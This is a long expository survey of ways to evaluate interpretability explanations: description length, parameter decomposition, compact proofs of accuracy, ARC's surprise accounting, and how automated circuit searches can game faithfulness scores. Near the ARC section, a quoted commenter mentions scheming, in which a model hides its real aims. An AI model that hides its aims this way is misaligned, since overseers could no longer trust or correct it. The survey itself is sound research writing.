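The penalty for a subcomponent that is active *n* times is roughly *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n*. One that is active 512 times has a penalty of 512 × 9 = 4,608, while two that are active 256 times each have a total penalty of 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096. Splitting a mixed subcomponent therefore lowers the penalty.

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD decomposed the 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 were still in use at the end of training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Naming 205 out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits by the earlier formula.

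The next table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss (nats) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| important ones in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
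| only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The full set of subcomponents reproduces the model well. But removing every subcomponent with an importance of 0 raises the loss by 0.22 nats, so some of them must matter, at least in combination. Correcting the predictions made by the remaining 205 or so would take about a third of a bit per token.

These results still compare well with those from SAEs. The GPT-4 SAE that recovered 10% of training compute replaced activations at only one layer, while VPD covers all the attention layers and MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that such percentages are only comparable if the two models used their training compute about equally well. VPD also lost less performance than transcoders with a similar number of active parts, under all three counting methods they used. That advantage disappeared when they trained both on the same objectives.

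### Short descriptions that explain little

The length of a description depends on the code. For example, a circuit might consist of all 1,000 edges among some set of GPT-2 Small's 156 nodes. Listing the edges one by one takes 15,000 bits, giving the circuit's number in a list of all possible 1,000-edge selections takes 6,400, and marking each node as in or out takes 156. In theory, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can easily be larger than the difference between two rival explanations. A comparison is only fair if the researchers choose the code before they see which explanation it makes shorter.

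Mechanistic description length can also be short for a lookup table whose components have nothing to do with how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing a separate component for each training input, chosen to give the model's output on that input. One last component makes the sum equal the original weights but isn't needed for any input. With a million inputs, exactly one component is active each time, and identifying it takes only 20 bits.

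The requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination rules out the lookup table. Leaving a few of the other inputs' components switched on would usually change the output, so the decomposition would fail. The formula alone doesn't rule out the table, so the quality of a parameter decomposition depends at least as much on its ablation tests as on its bit count.

A shorter code can also be harder to read. One of the shortest codes for GPT-2's activations is the text itself. A token takes at most 15.6 bits, and a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 can run it on the text to get every activation exactly. The copy has to be sent only once, like an SAE's dictionary. This code is about 90 times shorter than the SAE's 1,405 bits, but the receiver learns nothing about what the activations mean.

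Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes with a separate requirement, *independent additivity*. A person should be able to understand each feature on its own, and the explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. An SAE's dictionary allows this because it adds the features' vectors together, whereas running GPT-2 on a text mixes everything. The requirement seems right, but it means description length can only rank explanations that are already readable.

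Parameter decomposition has a similar gap. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short list of weights isn't a short account of the computation, because the subcomponents also interact at the model's neurons. Two hundred subcomponents that act separately would be much easier to understand than two hundred that all affect the same neurons, even though the two lists could be the same length. They say nobody yet has a principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

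### A manual as long as the model

The dictionary matters most when the goal is to explain everything a model does. The commenter's estimate that a 10-terabyte model would need a manual of about 10 terabytes is in effect an argument about compression. A manual complete enough to predict every output would be another encoding of the model, and a model can be compressed only so far. Someone could write parts of the manual only when a question required them, but the full manual would still be enormous. The commenter added that a description can be sparse and short for each input without being small in absolute terms.

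In VPD, each attention subcomponent consists of 1,536 numbers and each MLP subcomponent of 3,840, so the 205 active at one position contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed. But all 9,972 subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full dictionary is about as large as the weights it describes. Labels in plain English might be much shorter, but they would also be less exact.

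Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three decomposition methods, suggested that AI systems could do much of the reading. He also replied that the accuracy an explanation needs depends on its use. In MDL terms, the use determines which errors are worth correcting with a longer description.

In their 2026 paper, Sharkey and his co-authors suggest a way to build this choice into a decomposition. VPD currently treats most subcomponents as either important or not. A future version could instead predict how much accuracy each one adds. A user could then start with a short, rough description of what the model does on an input and lengthen it until it is accurate enough.

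## Proof length and surprise

One can also measure an explanation by how much work it saves in proving that a model performs well, instead of by counting bits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn explanations of a small transformer into proofs of a lower bound on its accuracy. The size of an explanation is then the amount of computation in the proof, and its fidelity is how close the proved bound comes to the real accuracy.

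### From an explanation to a proof

Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes a model's weights and outputs a number. The second is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the computation, so the length of the proof is roughly the length of the program's *trace*, the record of every step the program takes. Gross and colleagues estimate this length by counting arithmetic operations.

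Two such proofs require no understanding of the model. A brute-force proof runs the model on every possible input and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A trivial proof gives a lower bound of 0% on accuracy, which takes no computation and is true of any model. The first corresponds to an explanation that cites the whole model, and the second to one that cites nothing. An explanation is useful if it leads to a tighter bound than other proofs of the same length, or to a shorter proof of the same bound.

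### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task they call max-of-K. Each model has one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 weights. The task has 64<sup>4</sup>, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models answer 99.92% of them correctly on average.

The output is a sum of contributions from the head and from a direct path that bypasses it. The researchers explain the model in three steps:

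- The head's queries and keys (its *QK circuit*) make it attend to larger numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, more or less regardless of the last number in the sequence, which supplies the query. Even if the other three numbers are all 40, a single 41 gets 53% of the attention.
- The head's values and output weights (its *OV circuit*) copy whatever number it attends to. This fails for some numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of numbers that small.
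- The direct path and the order of the numbers have almost no effect.

The first shortcut is to check simpler sequences. Because the head outputs a weighted average, Gross and colleagues can prove that the model is right about a sequence if it is right about certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For (10, 25, 41, 30), these include (10, 10, 41, 30) and (25, 25, 41, 30). Many inputs share the same simpler sequences, so the number of cases grows with 64<sup>3</sup> instead of 64<sup>4</sup>. The program also assumes the worst ordering instead of trying each one, and multiplies the weight matrices together once and reuses the results. The proof becomes about four million times shorter, and the bound is still 95.3%.

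Shorter proofs avoid going through combinations of three numbers. Since the head pays little attention to numbers far below the largest, the program can put all of these in one group and assume that the head copies whichever does the most harm. Here are some of the 102 strategies the researchers tried:

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
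| check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, but bounding connected parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| two numbers, with a simplified direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| the same, with a cruder bound on the simplification's error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The fourth row shows how much worse the bound gets when a proof ignores how parts of the model vary together. Suppose one part adds *y* to the right answer's lead and another subtracts *y*, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 10, so the total is always 0. A program that finds the worst case for each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses *y* = 0 for the first part and *y* = 10 for the second. The better proof first moves the second part's average dependence on *y* into the first part, so the two cancel.

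The proof in the last row guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The model is the same in the last two rows, and the direct path hardly affects its answers. The guarantee is weak because the crude bound allows for far larger errors than the simplification makes.

Gross and colleagues also count how many numbers someone would need to measure to describe the model's behaviour, given the structure that a proof assumes. The count is about a billion for brute force, or 64 outputs for each input, and between about 8,000 and 16,000 for the proofs in the second row and below. Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers to measure, which supports the idea that they are based on more understanding of the model.

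### The length to compress

The second proof in the table takes about 4,000 operations for every weight in the model, so it is much longer than a list of the weights. It is short only compared with brute force, which takes 140 trillion operations. The case for compact proofs depends on the claim that brute force is the right comparison, because an explanation should compress the trace of running the model on all the data rather than the list of weights.

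For a language model, the trace would cover every token of the training data. Even a manual as long as the model could then greatly compress the trace, provided someone could use it to establish the model's loss without running the model on all that text. Comparing the manual to the trace seems right if the question is why the model performs well, since the weights alone don't answer that. But a person would still have to read the whole manual.

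Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, judge four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because the approach takes many of these criteria into account, including accuracy and simplicity.

### Why a false explanation cannot earn a good bound

The program may use an explanation to decide what to compute, but its output must be a valid bound even if the explanation is false. So it must either check each claim it relies on or allow for the error the claim would cause if false. Gross and colleagues compare this to a *pessimal ablation*, which sets the unexplained parts of the model to the values that hurt performance most. A false claim can score 100% in causal scrubbing because its errors cancel on average, but a worst-case bound doesn't average over errors.

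A tight bound is evidence for an explanation only if the proof is also short. A program could ignore a false explanation and still compute the exact accuracy by running the model on every input. A tight bound also doesn't support any claims in the explanation that the program never used.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks it studies receive two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and predict the result of applying both. Earlier researchers had proposed two accounts of how such networks work. According to one, the *coset* explanation, each neuron treats certain families of rearrangements alike, such as all those that move a particular object to a particular place.

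Wu and colleagues found more structure in the weights and wrote a program that tests it in three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its right answer beats every wrong one. The idealised network is so symmetrical that one run establishes this for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.
3. For each pair, bound how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than the difference, the real network must be right.

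Across 100 trained networks, the program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and close to 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. The average bound for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. The failed proofs exposed gaps that Wu and colleagues had not noticed.

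A proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. The neurons do treat those families alike, as the explanation says, but it leaves so much else unspecified that the worst case is very bad. The researchers may also have translated it into a proof inefficiently. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor bound is only weak evidence against it. They found the reverse for causal interventions. The tests earlier researchers used to check the coset explanation gave similar results on a network for which it could not be true.

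### Small errors that add up

The attention scores in the max-of-K model form a 64-by-64 table that a single rank-one matrix approximates with little error. That matrix is about 620 times as strong as the next component. But the table is a product of several weight matrices, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each one separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting proof useless.

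Errors with no known pattern tend to cancel in practice, but a proof can't assume that they do. If 10,000 errors each add or subtract 1 at random, their sum is typically about 100, but the worst case is 10,000. Depth makes this worse because later layers can amplify earlier errors. If each layer adds an error of 1 and might double the errors it receives, the bound after 12 layers is 4,095. Gross and colleagues suspect that why such errors stay small in a real network often has no short explanation.

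*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend compact proofs to language models. Until then, researchers had written a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. The paper describes a general procedure that starts from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs activations at many layers from one set of features. The procedure follows these features through the network and bounds the error that each layer adds. Some of that error arises because several features affect the same neuron, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

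The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied about 30% of the total input from features. Adding a penalty for interactions raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The larger share should allow tighter proofs, but according to the paper, its current procedure would probably still give no useful bound for a full model.

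A less ambitious option is to prove something about a small region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) certifies properties of attention, such as which positions receive the most attention, for all small perturbations of an input. Such a guarantee can show that a finding holds beyond one exact input, but it doesn't explain a model's average performance.

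### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the max-of-K study, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's main objection, given in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (published alongside the study), is that proving a lack of structure is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise.

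ARC proposes *heuristic explanations* instead. These give a best guess based on the assumption that parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For example, the estimate for how often each digit appears in π is one tenth, which someone who finds a pattern in the digits can revise.

To judge such an explanation, ARC adds up surprise, measured in bits. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The formula is

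total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts the things in the explanation that worked out by chance. The sum resembles a two-part code, where the first term corresponds to proof length and the second to the tightness of the bound.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the two. The task is to explain why the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

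| Patterns noticed so far | Surprise of explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| the NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE carries one bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output to log<sub>2</sub>(4/3), or 0.415 bits. This observation removes more than half of the surprise, even though it isn't a proof and its estimate of 75% is wrong.

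The pattern of NOT gates involves 15 comparisons between the halves, at 1 bit each. By itself, this pattern makes the halves disagree only slightly more often than chance, so the total hardly falls. The last pattern adds 7 bits for seven pairs of gates and completes the explanation. The bottom half is the exact negation of the top, just as "not A or not B" is the negation of "A and B", so one of the two is always true.

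A code for the outputs alone could be much shorter than 23 bits, since "always TRUE" describes them perfectly. But that description would not explain why this circuit produces them.

ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. In this example, ARC built the bottom half by negating a random top half, so there was no further pattern to find. A lookup table can also count as a good explanation if no other explanation has a lower total, as might happen when a network has simply memorised facts.

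Calculating a behaviour's surprise requires knowing its probability, which is a problem for rare behaviours. A suggestion in the comments on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is to establish a weaker fact by sampling, such as that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time. The best explanation of that fact is probably still the 23-bit one, which shows that the output is always TRUE.

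### The price of giving up proof

A heuristic explanation of the max-of-K model gives estimates much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds are, because it approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. But an estimate can be wrong in either direction, and it depends on which patterns someone has pointed out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which introduced ARC's approach, includes cases where cherry-picked arguments keep an estimator from reaching a reasonable answer in finite time.

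*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates were predictably 5% too low, it should already have raised them. The paper also reports barriers to building accurate estimators for two specific problems. So there is not yet a general procedure for heuristic estimates that could replace a proof's guarantee.

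### ARC's tests on small networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The models ARC has studied most are recurrent networks that read a list one number at a time and are trained to find the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest of these reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC showed that the network behaves as a simple linear formula in each of six regions of its input space, and then counted the surprise of the explanation:

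- 14 bits for the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them;
- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions;
- 22 bits for the two coefficients being equal to within one part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions.

The total is about 40 bits. Almost no surprise is left over, because the near-equality predicts the error rate. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about 40 bits' worth of selection, so it regards this network as fully understood.

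A network with 32 parameters took more work, and ARC says it "more-or-less" understands it. The next network ARC has studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Several track the largest number so far with one entry left out. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is 99% accurate, but could not turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The max-of-K model has almost 20 times as many parameters and a simpler mechanism, so parameter count alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain.

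For practical purposes, ARC now mostly uses another test. *Competing with sampling* proposes that an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one obtained by running random inputs with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match when estimating ordinary accuracy. For a typical max-of-K model, 10,000 random inputs would usually give the accuracy to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

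Knowing the structure helps most when estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results. Waiting to observe the disaster would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples.

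An explanation could pass this test just by stating the answer, so ARC requires it to support good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation may be as long as the network, and no person has to be able to read it. Its purpose is to improve an algorithm's estimates, which makes it very different from a circuit of 26 heads.

In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that the approach had beaten sampling on networks with random weights. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how averages, variances and more complicated correlations change from layer to layer, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC has since opened a contest to improve on these algorithms, with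 at least $100,000 in prizes.

The method doesn't yet work for trained networks, because the algorithm leaves out correlations that training can make important. ARC hopes to record this structure as training creates it. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* wrote that an explanation would also have to cover scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, without spending space on the countless other details that, like scheming, contribute nothing to performance. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that the centre had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a year earlier. But another ARC researcher wrote that the centre still didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate.

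## What happens when a search optimises the measure

Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit by studying GPT-2 Small by hand, and they scored it afterwards. Most circuits now come from automatic searches that optimise size and recovery directly. Khadka's reinforcement learning agent, for example, earns a reward whenever removing edges increases

*w*(1 − *k*/*K*) − *λ* max(0, *τ* − *f*),

where *k* is the number of edges that remain out of *K* = 3,000 candidates, *f* is the circuit's recovery and *τ* is the target. Because *λ* is much larger than *w*, missing the target costs a lot. Above the target, extra recovery earns nothing and removing edges always pays. The formula has no penalty for an edge that does one thing in the full model and another in the circuit.

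*Gaming* means improving a measure without improving the explanation, and nobody has to intend it. A search that compares thousands of circuits will return one that works by accident if it scores best.

### A replication on simple stories

In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers and described the results in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The author trained one dense model and three sparse ones on a dataset of simple stories. All had two layers, and between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of the sparse models' weights were nonzero. There were three tasks:

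- *Pronouns:* continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she".
- *Simplified IOI:* continue "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with "her".
- *Questions:* end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

The main result mostly held up. On pronouns and IOI, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On questions, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but the author found several serious mismatches when comparing them with the models they came from.

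The first test used a nonsense version of the pronoun task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a probability above 95% for the correct word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

The nonsense task needed more nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. The model also already distinguishes male from female names, so the search may only have had to connect that distinction to two odd words. Still, anyone who saw only the circuit's size and loss would conclude that the model has a compact mechanism for writing "when" after women's names.

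Scoring the circuit by its KL divergence from the full model would probably expose this error, because the full model presumably gives "when" a very low probability there. KL divergence wouldn't help much on a task that the model does perform, since a circuit can produce the same answers as the model by a different mechanism.

### Nodes that change their meaning

One pronoun circuit used a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit included none of the head's query or key nodes, so within the circuit the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the head's value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average over all words carried the gender of the name. The circuit therefore omits how the full model finds the name.

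In other circuits, the author found nodes whose activations had one meaning in the circuit and another in the full model:

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, layer 0 | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| IOI, layer 1 attention output | shows the gender of the first name at the last word | doesn't depend on the first name at the last word |
| Questions, layer 1 MLP output | negative on questions, near zero otherwise | doesn't separate questions from statements |

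The top row is the mildest case, because the node's activation is higher for male names than for female names in both columns. In the other two rows, a description that is correct for the node in the circuit is wrong for the same node in the model. Pruning changes the inputs to the remaining nodes, and Geng and colleagues also blamed this change for their misranked circuits. Comparing every cited node's activations with and without the ablation takes two runs per prompt and would have caught all three cases.

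### Two rules that fit the same prompts

The most worrying result concerns the simplified IOI task. In every prompt used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders. Two rules then give the same answers:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

Only the first rule is right in general. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", both names are male, so the first rule correctly gives "him" but the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% when the two names differed in gender and 81% when they didn't, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule.

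Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points and data orders, 77 produced a circuit that reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had implemented the second rule. Loss on the pruning prompts could not distinguish them from the circuits that used the first rule.

The author concludes that the model must have been using the first rule. The model might also use the second rule a little, which would fit the drop from 89% to 81%. In that case, the bad circuits isolate a minor part of the model's computation rather than implement a new one. Their predictions of what the model does on same-gender prompts would still be badly wrong.

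### Layer norm and zero ablation

Part of the problem comes from *layer norm*, an operation that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to the direction that favours the right word, and the stream's typical size is 10. After rescaling, the signal is 5/10 = 0.5. A circuit with only two of these nodes adds 0.2. But if removing the other nodes shrinks the stream to a size of 0.4, the rescaled signal is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the two nodes appear to contribute as much as all 50.

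To prevent this, the author froze the scales: for each batch of prompts, the circuit used the divisors that layer norm computed in the full model. In the example, the two nodes would then produce a signal of only 0.02. Freezing made the circuits much larger at the same loss. It also made them better at same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. The author was surprised by this and could not rule out luck in the pruning settings, which were tuned once for each model and task and then reused in all 100 runs.

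The choice of ablation also affected circuit size. Gao and colleagues fix ablated nodes at their mean, while the author switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave smaller circuits. The author later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. This surprised a commenter whose team had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. Trying several procedures and keeping the one that gives the smallest circuit at a given loss is itself a search, so the researcher was optimising the measure, just as the pruning algorithm was.

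According to the author, the results show that the pruning algorithm is flawed but give little evidence about whether training sparse models is a good idea. They also don't show how common such failures are in Gao and colleagues' own circuits, which were found in larger models, on Python tasks and with mean ablation. Gao and colleagues found that sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller, but they compared two sets of pruned circuits, so gaming could have reduced the counts in both. The author recommends repeating the comparison with a more faithful search, because nobody can otherwise tell how the ratio would change.

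A better search needs a better score. The author's first attempt, which was unsuccessful, ranked nodes by how much ablating each one raised the loss, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and seemed uninterpretable, so they may only have kept the other activations in their normal range. The author wasn't convinced that a faithful circuit should have to include them.

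### Errors that the search makes cancel

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested a general explanation in the comments. A search that can ablate many nodes in a large network can choose important nodes whose effects cancel in exactly the way needed to get the right answer. Errors can also cancel in causal scrubbing, but by chance across random swaps, whereas this search looks for sets of ablations that cancel.

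The proposed remedy is to ablate only some of the uncited nodes at a time. *Stochastic ablation* picks them at random, while *adversarial ablation* uses a second optimisation to search for the subset whose removal does the most damage. If the uncited nodes don't matter, ablating any subset of them should be harmless.

The two methods differ most when the cancelling effects are spread over many nodes. Suppose half of the uncited nodes raise the logit difference by a total of 10 and the other half lower it by 10. The last three columns give the size of the resulting change, with a root-mean-square average for stochastic ablation:

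| Uncited nodes | Effect of each | Ablate all | Ablate each with probability ½ | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±10 | 0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 20 | ±1 | 0 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 2,000 | ±0.01 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |

Stochastic ablation easily detects two large effects that cancel but barely detects 2,000 small ones, whereas the adversary finds a change of 10 in every row. The commenter says that using an adversary would also make freezing layer norm unnecessary, because the adversary can leave on the nodes that keep the residual stream large and remove the ones that support the right answer.

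However, the test is too strict if the adversary can choose different ablations for each input. Every real network contains small, unstructured effects that vary between inputs, and such an adversary can combine them to lower the score of even a faithful circuit. The commenter's team therefore makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch. Ablating a node that consistently supports the right answer still lowers the score across the batch, but a node whose effect is noise can't do much damage because it raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others.

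Bushnaq and colleagues built this test into VPD, their method for splitting a language model's weights into subcomponents. If two subcomponents can be removed together but not separately, they count both as important, so passing the test can require a longer explanation. They then measured how far an adversary could push the model's predictions by removing only subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant:

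| Steps of adversarial optimisation | KL divergence from the model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the predictions are far worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would produce a divergence of less than 11 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps but clearly not to 160. They argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but they have no agreed number of steps to which a faithful decomposition should be robust. Two adversarial scores are therefore comparable only if the adversaries had the same restrictions and the same number of steps.

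Because adversarial ablation keeps the cited part running, it can still miss inactive backups, which require something like Wang and colleagues' subset test.

### Narrow sets of prompts

In the replication, the search exploited a gap in the prompts, which never contained two names of the same gender. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied how common such problems are. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. In GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each version, then tested each circuit on the other versions.

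Of 136 pairs of versions, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The study counts any shortfall larger than the sampling noise as a failure, so some of these failures may be small, but others were large. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and the model has to say what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object recovered 93% on those prompts but only 27% on prompts about the eighth.

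Such a failure has two possible explanations. The model may use different mechanisms for the two versions, which is the explanation Rai and colleagues favour. Or it may use one mechanism, and the search drops the part that the narrower prompts don't need. The many one-way failures fit both explanations. Either way, a circuit found on one template doesn't yet explain the whole task.

Using more varied prompts helps but creates another problem. Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and the boxes task, in equal parts and asked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. All the circuits in this comparison kept 5% of the model's edges:

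| Prompts used in the search | Recovery on addition | Recovery on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| addition only | 92% | −17% |
| boxes only | 12% | 60% |
| half of each | 92% | 70% |

The mixed circuit does at least as well as each specialised circuit on that circuit's task. Of its edges, 28% are in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. It is mostly the two circuits combined, but a researcher couldn't tell this from its score. If they assumed the prompts formed one task, they would describe a single mechanism that doesn't exist.

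Rai and colleagues therefore estimate how much each edge matters for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and then find a separate circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms, which still need testing on new prompts.

### Translations that do the work

The searches described so far choose parts of the model. Some methods also search for a translation between the model's activations and the variables in an explanation, and a powerful enough translation can do the task itself.

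Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied this problem for interchange interventions. Suppose the explanation says that a model solves IOI with one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on two prompts and take the activations at a middle layer.
2. Translate both sets of activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable.
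3. Copy those coordinates from one prompt to the other and translate the result back into ordinary activations.
4. Run the rest of the model and check whether it gives the name that the explanation predicts.

Researchers train the translation to make this succeed as often as possible. They usually allow only a rotation of the coordinates, which is linear. Sutter and colleagues also allowed invertible neural networks.

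They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that solves the task if there is no limit on the translation. If the activations at each layer still determine the whole input, the translation can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it and store the variable in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, it can output activations that make the later layers give the predicted answer, if such activations exist. Passing the test then provides almost no information about how the network works.

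Their experiments show that real searches can find such translations. In language models from the Pythia family, the nonlinear translation made the IOI explanation fit perfectly even when the weights were random and the model couldn't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation scored nearly 100% at every step tested, including before training. A linear translation came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

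The linear restriction therefore helps, but it has problems. Neural networks may encode some information nonlinearly, and a linear translation would miss it. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues don't offer a general rule for how complex the translation may be. A description-length measure should count the bits needed to state the translation, since otherwise the translation adds nothing to the measured length of the explanation.

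Researchers can catch some of these translations with well-chosen held-out data. The IOI translations worked on new prompts that used names from the training data, but accuracy was low when the prompts contained only new names. A random split of the prompts would not have revealed this failure.

### Random weights and random features

Sutter and colleagues' random models suggest a more general check, which is to apply the same method to a random network and a trained one. If the random network scores as well, the score is not evidence that the method has found something the trained network learned.

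Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to SAEs by training them on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers with the same average and spread. Then they measured *auto-interpretability*. In this test, a language model describes what examples of text that activate a feature have in common, then uses the description to pick out the words that activate the feature in other examples.

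In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. The gap was larger in small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks' scores therefore seem to come from structure in the text. A random network still responds differently to different words, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on a single word and can be accurately described as "active on this word".

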